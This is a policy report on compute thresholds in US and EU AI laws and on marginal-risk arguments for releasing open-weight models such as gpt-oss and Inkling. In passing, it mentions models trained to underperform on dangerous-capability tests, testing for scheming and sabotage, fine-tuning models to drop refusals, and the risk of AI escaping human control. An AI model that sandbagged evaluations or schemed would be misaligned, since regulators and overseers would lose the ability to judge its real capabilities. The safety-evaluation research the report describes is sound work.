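| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with a similar revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" also set an explicit minimum size of "tens of billions of parameters". The order's compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, since a specialized model could be dangerous with much less training. President Trump rescinded the order, as Özcan and colleagues note.

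SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut down models under their control. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. At $2 per chip hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million, so the two thresholds are nearly the same. If the price fell to $1, the same training run would cost $56 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A fixed cost threshold therefore exempts increasingly powerful models as computing gets cheaper.

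Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and directly rejected the size presumption. He wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no separate rule for small models. It requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, and developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents. Even counting the compute used to train its parent and teacher models, Llama 3.2 3B is at about a fourteenth of SB 53's threshold.

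New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That would have included some models that fall below a threshold based on compute alone, but few small ones. At $2 an hour, $5 million pays for 2.5 million H100 hours, more than OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no distillation clause.

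The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare nonetheless considers the result a licensing system in practice. That June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A small model is unlikely to be a priority, but its developer cannot confirm that with a simple calculation, as it could with a compute threshold.

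### Compute as a first filter

Compute can be a useful first filter without predicting risk precisely, as long as it directs attention to the models that most need examination. Hugging Face hosts about 2 million models, most of them minor variations on others, and a regulator could not examine them all. Even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP reduces the field to a few hundred. In 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

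The gpt-oss models, the best-tested family of small open models, offer some support for a high threshold. OpenAI's reported 2.1 million chip hours for gpt-oss-120b come to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Commission's assumptions, roughly a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. OpenAI's adversarial tests indicated that the model was also below the company's own danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity. This is known only because OpenAI ran tests that the compute threshold would not have required.

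A threshold used as a filter also needs a way to correct its mistakes. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification before release. The Commission can later designate a dangerous model that the threshold missed, but this works much better for closed models, because people may already have copied the weights of an open one.

### As capability per operation rises

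A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models through each year. If training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ by August 2025, 2.8 × 10²³ by August 2026, and 10²³ by about March 2027.

Some of that gain comes from compute used to train earlier models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, using 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.2 1B slightly outscored it on MMLU with about a fifth as much compute, calculated by the same formula. If the training of its 8B parent is counted, however, the small model took more than twice as much compute as GPT-3. Counting parents makes the threshold a better measure of what went into a model, but the cost of the next small model would still fall, because a developer can reuse a trained parent many times.

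Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability. Puri examined whether lower compute limits could stop misuse of small models. He measured the computing needs of five ordinary uses: object recognition in self-driving cars, protein structure prediction, transcription of customer calls, spam detection and the training of recommendation systems. Each required more compute than any of his simulated misuse campaigns. The compute used for a typical academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to block the campaigns would therefore also disrupt much legitimate research and business.

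Puri's result applies most directly to limits on access to chips, such as export controls, because he measured the compute needed to run the campaigns. The EU and state laws count the compute used in training, which is finished before a misuser downloads the model. Lowering those thresholds would not restrict a hospital that only runs a model, but it would cover more small developers. A safety-testing threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover a 600-million-parameter Qwen model that would cost roughly $146,000 to train at $2 per GPU-hour.

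Puri points out that training thresholds also do not account for the tools and extra computation that can make a small model more capable in use. Models adequate for abuses such as spam and simple fraud are already available below every threshold that triggers safety testing, and a new law could affect future releases but not existing copies of these models.

Puri suggests testing models for dangerous capabilities such as deception instead of inferring danger from compute. Testing measures danger more directly, but a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Tests also become outdated, so regulators would need skilled staff to keep them current. Compute remains useful for deciding which developers must pay for expensive tests.

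### How the thresholds can change

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new law, through a delegated act. So far, governments have mainly pushed it to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission still had not committed to a revision, even though tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

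California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027 while keeping the $100 million cost test. The 2023 federal order let the Commerce Department update the thresholds itself.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers spend more on training. If it is meant to cover every model that can do a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

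The AI Act follows the first approach. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. Benchmarks could help identify small models that keep up with the most advanced ones despite using little compute, but the EU has no official standards for such tests yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Even with good benchmarks, a small model that matched a flagship from two years earlier would not automatically face the strictest duties. The Commission would have to designate it because of its impact, preferably before its developer published the weights.

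## The argument that comparable models are already available

A compute threshold exempts a small model because training it took few resources. Developers of open models increasingly give another reason for their releases, which is that people can already download something about as capable. This is an argument about marginal risk. (Marginal here means additional, not small. Some open models have had a large marginal risk.)

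OpenAI used both this argument and the argument from size for GPT-2 in 2019, and Google used this argument for the first Gemma models in 2024. Small models have since caught up with older large ones, which weakens the argument from size but not this one. In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines relied on this argument for Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters.

### Added risk compared with what

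Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They note that comparing two models is easier than estimating the total risk from either, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

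*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a new small model is as good at writing phishing emails as ten models that people can already download. Its marginal risk could be considerable compared with a world without language models, but close to zero compared with those ten.

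*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

### The six steps

In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question about open models and found little evidence on it. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for answering it, based on the way computer security experts analyze threats. It has six steps:

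1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who they are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those existing risks and defenses.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
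6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was the use of open models to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, but defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

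The other case was fake sexual images of real people. Before open image generators existed, people also made these images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them depicting women. But open models made this abuse much easier for people without technical skill, because someone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share the result. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and few good defenses. Many of the image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and these modest hardware needs add to the danger because nobody can realistically stop the models from spreading.

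A finding of low marginal risk can become outdated even if the model it describes stays the same. The conclusion about security flaws, for example, depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs rechecking because in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws and written working attacks for them, and in November Britain's cybersecurity agency linked a rise in attacks partly to cheap open models.

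Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could not establish on their own that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, describes an MIT study as a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed models or web search.

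The procedure doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding, and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It can also be used to compare opening a model's weights with offering the same model through an API. This is probably the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between the two, because it isolates what opening the weights would add.

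### gpt-oss against DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b against the company's own danger thresholds and also asked whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible in biology with DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

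| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with other open models |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hard-to-find laboratory knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly better than the other open models |
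| Four tests run with SecureBio, average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing; Qwen and Kimi not tested |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Its comparison with other models probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, since OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models and gave most of them no web browser. When OpenAI tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near the same level on most of the tests. This supports OpenAI's conclusion about biology, but for cybersecurity OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own closed o3 model.

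OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. During testing, Alibaba and Moonshot released their own models, OpenAI added them to the comparison, and gpt-oss no longer stood out. Those two releases strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss. By this standard, a developer whose model is too far ahead of the others can wait for them to catch up and then release it.

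Petropoulos and colleagues criticize this kind of release decision for relying on "a moving target" and a company's internal rules, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI did get outside advice, but on a narrower question. METR (2025), which made 17 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, focused on whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach OpenAI's High level. It considered only changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

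The comparison also left out size. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* acknowledges that it counted only test scores and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 GB and fit on one data-center chip. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek R1 needs about 336 GB, or five such chips, and Kimi K2 needs about 500 GB, or seven. A model that only matches its competitors' scores can still add risk if it is much smaller, because more people can run it privately. The added risk may be modest when people can rent access to the larger models, but it comes from the model being small, which the presumption treats as a sign of low risk.

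### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). It also announced Inkling-Small, but held back the weights because it had not finished testing that model, as Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reported. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates its release to July 30. Thinking Machines could have argued that the larger model's results covered the smaller one, but it published the larger model first and tested both. (Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, so it is more than twice the size of gpt-oss-120b.)

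Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test:

- The company's own evaluations covered weapons, hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar. The paired prompts used text, images and audio in 17 languages.
- Four outside organizations tested for dangerous knowledge, general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, and behavior such as scheming or sabotage.
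- The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking.

Both models performed in line with other open models in Thinking Machines' own tests. The versions trained not to refuse gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offered. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

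The company called a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". Besides making this comparison, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customization or its accessibility could make existing capabilities easier to misuse. OpenAI's comparison of scores left out these factors.

Thinking Machines published less evidence than OpenAI. Its post gives no scores and does not name the models used for comparison. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss was below a fixed danger threshold as well as close to its competitors, whereas Thinking Machines only reported how its models compare with existing ones, so readers can't tell how dangerous those existing models already were. The post also describes training the models to comply with requests, which reveals what they can already do. It doesn't describe giving them further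 training in biology or hacking, as OpenAI did and a skilled misuser might do.

Thinking Machines also sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune a model while the company keeps the weights. The company can monitor those customers and withdraw their access, and it acknowledges that this carries less risk than publishing the weights. It found no material added risk when it compared Inkling with other open models, but that comparison does not measure how much risk publishing the weights added beyond offering Inkling through Tinker.

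### How small increases accumulate

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that a model scoring 60 or more on some test is too dangerous to publish, and that the best open model scores 41. Developers may release a new model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one available. If each release uses the full allowance, the best score after n releases is

Rₙ = 41 + 3n

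| Release | Score | Increase over the last release | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| Sixth | 59 | 3 | 18 |
| Seventh | 62 | 3 | 21 |

The seventh release crosses the threshold, although it adds no more than the first did. If a developer had proposed the same model at the beginning, the rule would have blocked it for adding 21 points. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because a real increase of 3 points could go undetected when results are uncertain by several percentage points, as some of OpenAI's were for gpt-oss.

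In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI gave this warning about its own method and called for developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons with earlier open releases as a condition for new ones, calling the practice "a slippery slope". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected.

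Developers can also use existing models to train new ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used text generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. An open model can therefore make a later model more capable and also make releasing that model look less risky by comparison.

A fixed limit would stop the seventh release in the example if developers kept to it. But several companies have reserved the right to adjust their limits. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if another developer released a High-capability model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, say publicly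 that it was making the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are serious, but they still let the least careful developer influence everyone else's limit.

Meta's framework had a related weakness. It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally dangerous models are available, neither counts as critical, because the catastrophe could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues compare this problem to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some places would hold all the operators liable.

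A good argument for releasing a dangerous model is that if one just like it is already public, withholding it may protect nobody while depriving researchers and businesses of its benefits. Williams and colleagues say that, in cases of misuse, this argument holds only if misusers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The second is especially doubtful when the new model is small, because someone who cannot run an existing trillion-parameter model may be able to run a smaller one that performs equally well.

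The reply is also weaker for accidents. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and discusses whether a second laboratory with equally poor security would make the first one's conduct acceptable. Adding the second laboratory would raise the chance of at least one pandemic within a year from 11% to 21%. Open models resemble these laboratories when each brings in new users whom it might mislead or harm, but less so when a criminal needs only one model and already has it.

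A developer can keep the useful part of the argument by comparing its model with the latest releases, a baseline from a fixed date, and an absolute limit. The first comparison shows what withholding the model would achieve, and the second shows the cumulative increase since that date. In the example, the fixed baseline would show an 18-point increase by the sixth release, before any model had exceeded the limit.

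### GPT-2 and GPT-3 in hindsight

Small open models now outperform GPT-2 and GPT-3 on academic tests. If the earlier models were as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the harm should have appeared once anyone could run an equally capable model. It apparently has not, and this is the main argument that OpenAI was too cautious.

The argument is fairly strong for GPT-2. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release, and the generated stories in the Cornell experiments hardly changed readers' views. GPT-3 is harder to judge because OpenAI kept control of it and cut off customers who misused its models, so its record cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had published the weights. The open models that have matched GPT-3 since February 2023 provide better evidence, though by then people had more experience with AI-written text.

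Evidence about spam and disinformation during those years is too limited to confirm or rule out OpenAI's fears. Kapoor and colleagues found that a 2023 study of disinformation and another of targeted phishing both left out existing defenses and evidence of marginal risk. SlashNext's phishing figures do not isolate AI's effect.

Still, better text generation probably did less damage than OpenAI expected. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Puri's historical cases also suggest that writing was rarely the main obstacle. If so, making it easier would help propagandists and fraudsters only a little. This explanation fits the record, although incident reports probably miss some misuse of private copies.

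Defenders of caution can argue that the harms came later, from other open models. Open image generators have caused clear harm through fake sexual images, including images of children, and in 2026 attackers used cheap open language models in a growing number of cyberattacks. These cases are good evidence against assuming every open model will turn out as GPT-2 did. But they don't show that OpenAI was right about GPT-2, because image generators do something different and the language models used in the cyberattacks are far more capable.

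Another argument for the delay is that it gave people time to prepare. GPT-2's staged release gave them only about six months. GPT-3 stayed ahead of open models for 32 months, so the argument is more plausible there. But the models also helped people build defenses, such as the disinformation detectors that Kapoor and colleagues cite, so a longer delay could have slowed some of that preparation.

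The most persuasive defense of caution about current models is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were well below the level at which a release could be catastrophic. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* sets that level at the ability to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that openly releasing models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, 100,000 expected deaths a year would imply an annual chance of about one in 300.

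At those odds, there would be a 98% chance of no such pandemic in seven years. So several years without harm are weak evidence that a model won't cause this kind of disaster. They are much better evidence about spam, which would happen constantly if it happened at all.

Open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of AI's risks. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths because they reduce the chance that AI escapes human control, and so does not conclude that people should campaign against these releases. Someone who thinks that chance is lower, or expects less from outside research, would have good reason to disagree. The author also supports filtering dangerous virology data out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

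Leading developers' models have since approached the level the post describes. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Open models were less than a year behind closed ones. GPT-2's record is weak evidence that an open model with those abilities would be safe to release, even a small one.

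OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated in hindsight, although a short delay could have been reasonable when nobody knew how people would use the model. A developer whose new model only matches GPT-2 or GPT-3 at writing text can cite several years of experience with similar models. A developer whose small model matches gpt-oss-120b has a much shorter record to cite and needs tests of what its own model can do.
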